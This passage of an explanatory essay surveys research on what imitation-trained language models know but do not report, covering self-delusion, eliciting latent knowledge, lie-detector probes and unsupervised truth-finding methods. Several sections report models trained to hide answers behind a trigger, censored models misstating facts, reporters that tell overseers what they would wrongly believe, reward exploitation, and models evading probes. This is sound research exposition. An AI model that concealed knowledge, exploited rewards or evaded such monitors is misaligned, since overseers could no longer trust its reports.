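Sampling from the left-hand side is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as the demonstrator would after seeing that value. The clone in effect makes up an X-ray and reports on it with complete confidence, which is the same error as inventing a stranger's birthday.

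A person in the clone's position would ask to see the X-ray, but the clone doesn't because the doctor never asked. Gao points out that if a developer forgets to supply one relevant fact, nothing in the output reveals that the model filled it in.

The opposite mismatch is less dangerous but wasteful. A model that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will still use a calculator as often as they did. It may also request information it already has, and then leave its own information unused, so that its decision is no better than a human's.

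### When a model takes its own words as evidence

The invented finding also makes the next sentence of the report unreliable. The doctor is always right, so in the corpus a report that says "fracture" always describes a broken bone. Once the clone has written "fracture", it therefore recommends a cast, as the doctor would, even though it only guessed the finding and the chance of a fracture is still 30 per cent.

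Suppose that the patient then mentions walking without pain, which 80 per cent of patients without a fracture can do but only 10 per cent of those with one. The chance of a fracture should now fall to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 5 per cent.

The clone keeps writing as if it were 100 per cent, because no symptom would outweigh a report by a doctor who is never wrong.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analysed this error and called it self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize, so an observer can correctly infer where the prize is from the expert's choice. A clone that doesn't know has to pick a box at random. If it then applies the same inference to its own choice, it becomes certain of a prize but gets a frog half the time.

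The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden facts that came before them. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what happens next. Someone watching the expert should believe

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a),

while someone who chose the action without knowing θ should believe

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a).

The only difference is the factor p(a | θ), which measures how strongly the expert's choice indicates the hidden fact. The notation do(a) marks an action that came from the model.

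A second example, with five slot machines, shows how the delusion can persist despite losses. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If a clone treats its own choice of machine as if the expert had made it, its odds that this machine is the best, rather than any given other, rise sixfold. A loss should then cut those odds to a third of their new value. The combined effect is to double the original odds, so the clone becomes more confident in a machine each time it picks it and loses.

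Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. The clone that treated its own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine in two runs. The clone that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. These runs only illustrate the mathematics, but *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes the same failure under the name "latching", in which a learner trained only on recorded demonstrations picks a machine at random and keeps playing it indefinitely.

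Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm in a language model if the user's messages reveal the hidden facts, but a lot if the messages are ambiguous. They also warn that if published model output enters the next corpus as ordinary writing, training on it will confirm the earlier model's guesses.

### Remedies for missing information

One remedy is a training method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching. The model takes its own action, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows it the right next action. A doctor with the X-ray would read the clone's unfinished report and write the next sentence. After a wrong "fracture", the doctor would write a correction, so the clone would learn that its own findings are unreliable. In the experiments on latching, learners that trained on their own behaviour in this way matched the expert wherever the problem could be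 solved from what they observed.

A fixed corpus can't provide these lessons because it only records what doctors wrote after their own sentences, not what they would have written after the clone's. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from recorded demonstrations alone, and said solving it would require assumptions about the hidden facts.

Reinforcement learning is a partial substitute. Gao notes that an overconfident model earns less reward, so training pushes it towards appropriate caution. This works only if the reward penalises confident mistakes, which most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined do not. Gao also warns that a model may exploit flaws in the reward, and that the usual penalty for moving away from the original clone discourages useful changes in confidence as much as any other change.

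*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes another proposal, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain what the demonstrator would do. It has formal guarantees, but nobody has found a way to compute it at a practical scale.

Causal imitation theory works out when missing information does harm. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) imagine learning to drive from drone footage of a motorway. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the brake lights that drivers see. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the driver always does the right thing and scores 1. The brake light is on half the time whatever the footage shows, so a perfect clone chooses correctly half the time and scores 0.5.

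*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) proves exactly when a clone can be sure of matching its demonstrator, given a diagram of what influences what. The clone needs a set of visible facts that accounts for every connection between the demonstrator's action and the outcome, other than the action's own effect. Brake lights that the clone can't see break this condition because they affect both what the driver does and whether that action is safe. If they influenced the driver but had no bearing on safety, the clone could ignore them. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the condition to a series of decisions.

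The theory sometimes recommends ignoring information. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulated a robot in a maze with a compass that the wind disturbs. During the demonstrations, the compass reading correlated with the expert's turns, so ordinary imitators relied on it. When the wind changed, they walked into walls, and their success rate was close to zero. The two new methods left the compass out and reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average across the tasks. Leaving it out was not always enough. Behaviour cloning without the compass reached 89 per cent of the expert's rate in a medium-sized maze but only 71 per cent in a large one, where small mistakes added up and carried the robot off course.

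Tagor and colleagues had a causal diagram because they built the simulation, but nobody has one for the internet, where each writer knew different things that they didn't write down. Earlier text can partly make up for this. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) shows how an imitator can use the history of a demonstration to infer what the expert saw. For example, a prescription for painkillers and a follow-up appointment in six weeks suggest what the X-ray showed, provided the doctor wrote them and not the imitator.

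### Asking for a wiser author

Users can try to improve on the demonstrators by asking the model to imitate a better one. Sutskever expected that a good enough network could work out what an imaginary, very wise person would say. A prompt changes z in the formula for the clone, so it can certainly select among the authors in the corpus. A question written in the style of a medical journal gets answers like those of people who write for medical journals, which are usually better than average.

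Imitation becomes unreliable when a prompt describes an author whose insight is rare in the corpus or absent from it. Suppose that one document in a million is by a writer of exceptional insight and has a heading that says so. If one document in 10,000 is an advertisement or a novel with the same heading, about 99 per cent of the text under that heading is by somebody else. A model trained to imitate this corpus will usually respond to the heading by writing like the advertisements and novels. More specific prompts can improve the odds, but they can't make the model imitate an author better than any in the corpus.

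How well a model can write as such an author depends on how it generalises. The models of Abreu and colleagues could combine facts that were spread across several experts, and so answer as an imaginary author who knew more than any of the real ones. The chess experiments don't show how far this kind of generalisation extends, because the models received no ratings during training. A direct test would be to train a model on games labelled with the players' ratings, excluding players rated above 1500, and then ask it for the moves of a player rated 2000.

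Hubinger and colleagues examine this kind of prompting in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear under given circumstances, and ask what circumstances would best explain the text the user wants. If a user asks for research far beyond human ability, the most likely explanation may be that an AI system wrote it. The model would then predict what that system would write, including anything misleading. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise asking for work that humans could plausibly have produced, and describing circumstances in which they would have produced it.

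Following that advice means accepting a limit near the best work that people could do, which is still well above what most of them have published. The argument depends on the model being a very good predictor that reasons about where a text came from. Current assistants may not work this way, because post-training trains them to produce high-scoring answers regardless of who might have written them.

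A predictor that has not been given an X-ray cannot recover what it shows by imitating a different doctor. A wise doctor who hadn't seen the X-ray would ask for it, but the best doctors in the corpus have nearly always seen the X-rays they write about, so a predictor imitating them may invent a finding. Prompting it to imitate a more distinguished doctor may only make the invented finding sound more authoritative.

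### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a broader criticism in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. An agent that learns from experience acts, sees the result and can find out that it was wrong. A model that imitates people has no ground truth to learn from, Sutton argued, because nothing defines the right thing to say.

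Patel suggested that imitation could at least give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton replied that such a starting point is an initial belief about the truth, and that the idea makes no sense for a system with no standard of truth.

Some text reports what happened, as in Yudkowsky's examples of news stories and the results sections of papers, so real outcomes do correct the predictor, but only through what people chose to publish. The predictor can't run a different experiment to see whether its own idea works. The clone in the clinic has the same problem, because its training never includes what happened to a patient it misdiagnosed.

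Patel returned to the disagreement in an essay the following month. He accepted that what a human would likely say is not ground truth, but argued that imitation clearly helps models learn from ground truth later. His evidence was that developers had used reinforcement learning to turn pretrained models into systems that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaZero is a good example for Sutton's side, because it became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. But even random moves win some chess games against an opponent who also plays at random, so a beginner soon has wins to learn from. In mathematics, a random string of symbols almost never solves a problem, so a model that starts from random output would have almost no successes to learn from. The small model in Bay and Yearick's data had solved 88 per cent of its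 problems at least once within 256 attempts, and training against a verifier could reward those solutions. The model could produce them only because it had first imitated people who knew some mathematics.

This reply works only if there is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the reward comes from human ratings, the model learns to give answers that raters score highly, and Sutton's objection applies again to whatever the raters can't check.

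## Knowledge a model holds but does not report

If raters reward a false answer that they can't check, a model may give it even though it learned the true one from the corpus. A user who receives the false answer can't tell whether the model lacks the true one. Three failures are possible, and each needs a different remedy.

| What went wrong | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus neither contains nor implies the answer | The birthday of someone no document mentions | New information, such as a birth certificate |
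| The corpus contains the answer, but the model did not learn it | A detail from a single obituary | More training, more varied wording or a larger model |
| The model learned the answer but does not report it | A fact that post-training taught it to withhold | Better questions, different training or a probe |

The last row also covers the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found, in which models could supply a fact in one context but not in another.

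Gekhman and colleagues estimated in 2025 how much knowledge small open models hold but do not report. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each model's activations for labelled answers. They then compared how often the probe and the model's output probabilities ranked a right answer above a wrong one. The probe did better by 40 per cent on average. In some cases, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts. A simple classifier can store few facts of its own, so most of this information probably came from the model.

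### Telling a hidden answer from a missing one

Police examiners sometimes name a stolen item among several plausible decoys and measure whether a suspect reacts more strongly to it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applied this idea to activations. The method starts with multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it is not told to conceal anything. For each question, it subtracts the average activations for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, then averages these differences across questions to get a direction. On a new question, the option furthest along that direction counts as the one the model recognises.

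Dingeto then instructed eight models to answer against what they knew. The probe still picked the correct option 70 to 87 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 40 per cent on questions the models could not answer. Adding the direction to the activations for a wrong option made one model choose that option 19 per cent of the time, while adding random directions did so 0.5 per cent of the time. The model therefore seems to use the information the probe reads.

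The method can also help distinguish hidden knowledge from forgotten knowledge. Dingeto trained a model to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and the probe found the correct option on 85 per cent of the questions where the model hid it. After unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, the probe did no better than on questions the model had never been able to answer. But other researchers have restored much unlearned knowledge with a little further training, so a low probe score does not prove the knowledge is gone.

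The main form of the probe requires someone to know which of the model's honest answers are correct, although Dingeto says that the probe needs no collection of labelled truths. A version without labels finds a similar direction. A model trained to evade the probe can defeat it. A low reading does not show whether the corpus lacked the answer or the model failed to learn it. Finding out requires searching the corpus, which most developers keep private.

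Researchers had made most of these models hide answers. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead studied openly available models that Chinese companies had trained to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model.

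The smaller Qwen3 model gave 26 per cent of these facts in ten attempts at each question, and 73 per cent after further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. The examples contained none of the sensitive facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. Training on ordinary chat data also made answers more truthful, which suggests that some of the improvement came from weakening the censorship rather than from teaching honesty. No method eliminated false answers.

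The models could also identify many of their own falsehoods. They did almost as well as the uncensored model when asked to judge an answer as if another model had written it. Asking them directly whether they had just given an inaccurate answer was less reliable, and the smaller model reported an inaccuracy more often after true answers than after false ones.

These facts were recoverable because the developers had trained on text about them. If censorship keeps a fact out of the corpus altogether, honesty training can't recover it.

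### The diamond in the vault

In all these experiments, the researchers could check the answers they extracted. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder case in a report on what they called eliciting latent knowledge. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally and can use, but does not report when asked.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor in the system forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible action. Suppose thieves take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. People watching the screen still see a diamond, but the predictor may need to represent the theft to forecast the footage accurately, for example to foresee what the camera will show if the picture falls over.

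The owners want to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An obvious way to train it is to reward it for matching people's labels of many situations, but this could produce at least two kinds of reporter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the difference: a "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence.

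Suppose people label 1,000 situations and the footage fools them in 10. A perfect translator disagrees with 10 labels and a perfect simulator with none, so training favours the simulator. If the owners somehow remove the 10 mistakes, both reporters match all 990 remaining labels, and which one training produces depends on how the network generalises. The owners won't find out which reporter they have until thieves fool the camera again, and they might not find out even then.

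More careful inspection would help, because people would be wrong in fewer situations, but a simulator can learn to predict careful inspectors too. Labels can rule out a simulator only if they include cases where people would normally be fooled but somebody has found the truth another way. These labels, called anchors, are scarce on the questions where the owners most need the reporter.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

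A capable model might generalise correctly despite its supervisor's mistakes. An OpenAI team led by Collin Burns tested this in 2023, using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model outperformed the small one, an effect the team called weak-to-strong generalization.

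*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measures how much of the performance gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model is recovered when the strong model is trained on the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 90 with correct labels and 75 with the supervisor's, it has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered about half on a collection of language tasks when its supervisor was comparable to GPT-2, but much less when it had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

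GPT-4 therefore copied some but not all of its supervisor's errors. Krestnikov's experiments suggest this is partly because errors are hard for a network to learn if it can't predict them. The OpenAI team warned that human errors might be easier to copy than a small model's. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it may already represent what people tend to get wrong.

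Harris and colleagues try to prevent a model from learning such systematic errors by describing the judge in each training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better judge than any in the data. In the vault case, the training examples might describe judges with one camera or five. The owners would then ask for the answer that would satisfy a judge who can see everything.

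In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was. Each prompt stated the judge's suggestibility. When tested with a description of a judge who was not suggestible at all, the model averaged 73.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.5 per cent for a model trained without descriptions. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's habit of agreeing.

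This was a fairly easy test. Whenever accepting a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, the model already scored higher by giving the correct answer, so its training included the kind of reward that less suggestible judges give. The model also only had to add single digits.

Another experiment trained models on politically slanted articles and then asked for unbiased writing. A model trained with the slant stated in each prompt scored 64.8 per cent for even-handedness, compared with 49.8 per cent for one trained without those descriptions. The original model scored 82 per cent before any training on slanted articles, so the descriptions reduced the harm from the data but did not make the data useful.

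As with Sutskever's imaginary sage, training never checks the extrapolation to a judge better than any in the data.

### Looking for consistent answers

If human labels cause the problem, it makes sense to look for a method that doesn't use them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

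The researchers turn a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No". They record the model's activations for each. To remove the effect of the words themselves, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A simple probe then converts the activations into p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), the probabilities that each text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

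[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The part in square brackets enforces consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe trained on it alone could give every text a probability of 0.5. The other part rewards confidence. It is zero when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a probability of 0, so a probe trained on it alone could call everything false.

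| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency part | Confidence part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2 per cent of the time, after correcting for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the first probe did not find.

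Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting absurd answers before each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so although the result looks like a model imitating falsehoods while still representing the truth, the strange context may simply have confused it.

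The last two rows of the table show that the method cannot distinguish a probe that is right about every question from one that is wrong about every question, because both have a loss of zero. The same ambiguity arose with the three sources, which might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations and reported the better one, which is impossible when nobody knows the answers.

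One proposed solution uses the word "and". If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" produces a false statement, so whichever group the probe puts it in must be the false group. In principle, this shows which group is which without labels, provided that the model evaluates combined statements correctly.

### Other features that are just as consistent

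The loss leaves much more open than which group is true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can achieve a perfect loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it has an odd number. A probe that outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of

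[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0 + 0.

Ten questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and every set achieves this perfect score. A second theorem, which covers imperfect probes, shows how to convert any probe into one that gives whatever answers we choose with the same loss, once we correct a small asymmetry in the original formula.

These proofs don't show that training will find a useless probe, or that a simple probe can represent every possible set of answers. In practice, the probe that training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested the method when a feature other than truth was prominent.

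In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Without the added words, contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels classified the reviews well. With them, all three methods did no better than chance, and many of the probes from contrast-consistent search perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

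In a more realistic version, the researchers added a randomly chosen opinion to the prompt and attributed it to somebody called Alice. The probes' outputs matched Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another experiment, the prompt gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples explained that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search matched the answers Alice would give about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

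Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. Nothing in the methods without labels specified which feature the researchers wanted. Farquhar and colleagues add that the probes may not have tracked Alice's beliefs themselves. For example, when the prompt stated an opinion, a probe could succeed by detecting whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

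Even so, the experiments point to a serious problem for more sophisticated methods. A model of internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Many of these sets of beliefs are about as consistent as the truth, so adding more rules of logic may not single out the truth. The test with "and" can distinguish the truth from its exact opposite, but not from the opinions of someone who reasons logically from false premises.

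*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This might remove the difference between Banana and Shed, but the next most prominent feature may not be truth either.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that makes sense to the model. Their method, internal coherence maximization, covers up each label in turn and measures how well the model can predict it from the other labelled examples. It gives a set of labels the score

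U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I,

where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, I counts logical contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability.

Suppose two arithmetic problems each have a right and a wrong solution. If we label the four solutions correctly, the labels follow a pattern, and the model might give each one a probability of 0.9, for a total log probability of 4 ln 0.9, or about −0.4. Random labels with probabilities of 0.5 would give about −2.8. But labelling every solution "true" is also a predictable pattern, and could score higher, at −0.2. The method therefore also needs a logical constraint that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true.

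The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one label at a time, because checking every possible set of labels would take far too long. It repairs contradictions along the way and keeps every change that improves the score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with its first guesses. The researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

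| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels (%) | Accuracy with reference labels (%) | Contrast-consistent search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 63.0 |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0 | 78.1 | 67.0 |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 68.0 | 65.5 | 53.0 |

The reference labels were correct answers for the first two tasks and individual people's judgements for the third. The method largely avoids reversed labels because it uses the words "true" and "false", whose usual meanings the model learned from the corpus.

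One task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right only about 60 per cent of the time. A model trained on its own labels was right 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.5 per cent for one trained on correct labels. Giving the model human-labelled examples did not elicit its full ability. This is good evidence that unreliable supervision can hide an ability the model already has.

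Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it performed about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, scoring better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem did not include this preference. That failure is harmless, but a concept such as "what most people would accept" might be more prominent than the truth, and labels based on it might predict each other just as well as true labels do.

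The result on TruthfulQA is some evidence against this worry, since its questions are about misconceptions. But Namjoo and colleagues found that the style of an answer also helps to show whether it is correct on that test, so labels based partly on style could be predictable too. In another comparison, the model's labels worked better than labels with the same number of errors placed at random. Wen and colleagues suspect that the model's labels fit its own understanding better. If so, the remaining errors probably follow a pattern, which would make them harder to notice.

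### Three harder tests

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on convenient data, with equal numbers of true and false statements and no strong distractions. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these conveniences. They tested probes trained without labels and a less compute-intensive variant of Wen and colleagues' method, which repeatedly prompts a model with its own earlier labels. They also trained probes on an easy task with known answers, comparing the sizes of numbers, and applied them to harder tasks.

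**Features more prominent than truth.** The researchers asked which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct, and attributed one of them, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

The same thing happened without any added distraction. When the prompt was about whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The exceptions combined many probes. When the prompt was about political leaning, the labels matched leaning as intended. The methods seem to have found the more prominent feature in both cases, so their apparent success on political leaning was partly luck.

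Somebody looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless examples. Such unbalanced data is a problem for contrast-consistent search, which takes texts that affirm or deny that an example is correct and subtracts each group's average activations. If every training example is correct, all the affirming texts are true and all the denying texts are false, so the subtraction may remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Probes trained only on correct mathematics solutions performed significantly worse than those trained on balanced data. Probes trained only on incorrect solutions did as well as those trained on balanced data, or better, although the same argument applies to them.

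For the malicious commands, the researchers measured how often a method ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99 per cent of the training examples were harmless, no method trained on them scored above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, because it never used the unbalanced data, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

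**Questions without a definite answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and intermediate scores to opinions. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A figure of 50 per cent would mean that a method treated both kinds of statement alike. Every method without labels for these questions stayed below 60 per cent, even when it judged the mathematics well.

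The two hopes in the title are to combine many probes, in case one has found the truth, and to add labelled examples of an easy task to a search without labels. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Normalising clusters separately brought no appreciable improvement when the distraction was a professor's opinion. Some of the tests are artificial, especially the mixture of mathematics and politics, and the researchers did not test methods that retrain the whole model. But a developer who searches without labels because nobody knows the answers also has no way to notice that the search has failed.

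### Statements about which the model knows nothing

Probes trained on labels have a related weakness. A probe with only two outputs, true and false, has to choose one even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this on 16 open models, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether they were true.

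Common probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even when the researchers allowed them to abstain. The probes also worked much less well on subjects they had not been trained on, so one trained to recognise true statements about cities may partly be detecting something specific to cities.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the problem to three assumptions. The first is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line in the activations. The second is that human labels show what the model has learned. A person would label "Bissau is in Congo" false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for that label. The third is that the last token carries the relevant information. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at the word "Latvia", and the network need not carry the result forward to the full stop.

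The paper's own probe examines every token and has separate detectors for true, false and neither. It outperformed the other probes both on the subject it was trained on and on new subjects. The directions it found for true and false were far from exact opposites. Pushing activations along its truth direction made the correct continuation more probable, and the effect was almost three times as large as with a simple probe based on averages.

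A reliable signal for "neither" would help separate knowledge a model lacks from knowledge it holds but does not report. But the names of the invented places and medicines do not appear in any model's training data, so the probe may have learned to detect unfamiliar words. Real gaps often involve familiar names, as when a corpus mentions a famous author but never gives the author's birthday. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not test such cases.

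## Answers that the corpus implies but nobody wrote

A corpus may imply an answer that no document states, as two people's biographies together imply which of them was older. A model that lacks an implied answer only has to reason better. If the corpus doesn't imply the answer, as with a stranger's birthday, someone has to look for it outside the corpus.

Mathematics textbooks contain axioms and definitions, and a proof is a series of steps from them. The textbooks therefore already imply every theorem that anyone will ever prove from those axioms, and proving one takes no new observations. In physics, people can calculate what a theory predicts, but they need observations to find out whether the theory is correct.

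### A hidden city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can infer a fact that no single document contains. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos meaningless names such as City 50337, and trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, each giving the distance or compass direction between one of these places and another city. For example, one document said that Santiago was 11,800 kilometres from City 50337. No document said that City 50337 was Paris.

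Together, the documents imply the city's location. Its distance from Santiago places it somewhere on a circle around Santiago. Its distance from Sydney gives a second circle, which crosses the first at two points at most, and a third distance usually decides between them. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances and used known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model couldn't just copy the location of a nearby city.

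After training, the models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. They also gave the right local food a 57 per cent probability when the four alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The distances contain no information about food, so the models must have connected the meaningless name to what they had learned about France in pretraining.

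Another task used functions with random names. The models trained on individual input-output pairs and learned to write definitions of most of the simple functions, such as x + 14. They could also find an input from an output, although they had trained only on finding outputs from inputs. The reversal curse may matter less when a model learns a rule it already knows how to invert.

The results were much weaker on other tasks. When the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly. On a task with biased coins, all the GPT-3.5 models preferred the answer that a coin landed heads 80 per cent of the time, even when the true figure was 70. They gave the 80 per cent answer more probability when it was correct, so they had learned something from the flips.

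When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even though the documents gave distances to nearby Turkish towns that were enough to determine the answer. The model's bias towards a more famous city outweighed this evidence. Treutlein and colleagues chose five very large cities to avoid this problem, so the 56 per cent figure would probably be lower for obscure towns.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends this work to using facts learned earlier to infer the best explanation of new examples. After training on descriptions of invented chatbots, GPT-4o could identify at least one of them from examples of its replies. The study also suggests that Krasheninnikov's models, which learned more from reliable sources, were making the same kind of inference, since a source's reliability would explain why later answers agreed with it.

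All these experiments put the relevant evidence into a small, specialised training set. In an ordinary corpus, the same documents would be scattered among billions of irrelevant ones, and nothing would prompt the model to connect them until somebody asked a question that depended on them. A model that can reason at length can make the connection then, by recalling the distances or looking them up and calculating where the circles meet.

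### Search with a verifier

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with the prime factors of a large number. A verifier is a procedure that tests an answer without relying on what people wrote about it.

A verifier makes rare successes useful. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. In 50,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000 ≈ 99.3 per cent.

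A proof checker can pick out a single correct proof among thousands of wrong ones, whereas a majority vote would miss it. The model must still produce correct proofs often enough for the search to find one with a practical amount of computation, so it helps to start from a model trained to imitate mathematicians.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes an idealised version of this search in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, computers could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Nobody has found such a method. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that he was a long way from having an AI system fill in the details of his own informal proofs. He now acknowledges that less than five years later, models were finding the proofs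 themselves.

Anthropic describes one such search in unusual detail. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. It found a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis. The numerical checks couldn't prove the bound, but they could rule out wrong formulas with little effort, even plausible ones.

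Mathematicians increasingly check complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program verifies that every step follows from earlier ones. The result does not depend on how many people believe the theorem. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, but this is far less work than checking the proof by hand.

### Two open problems

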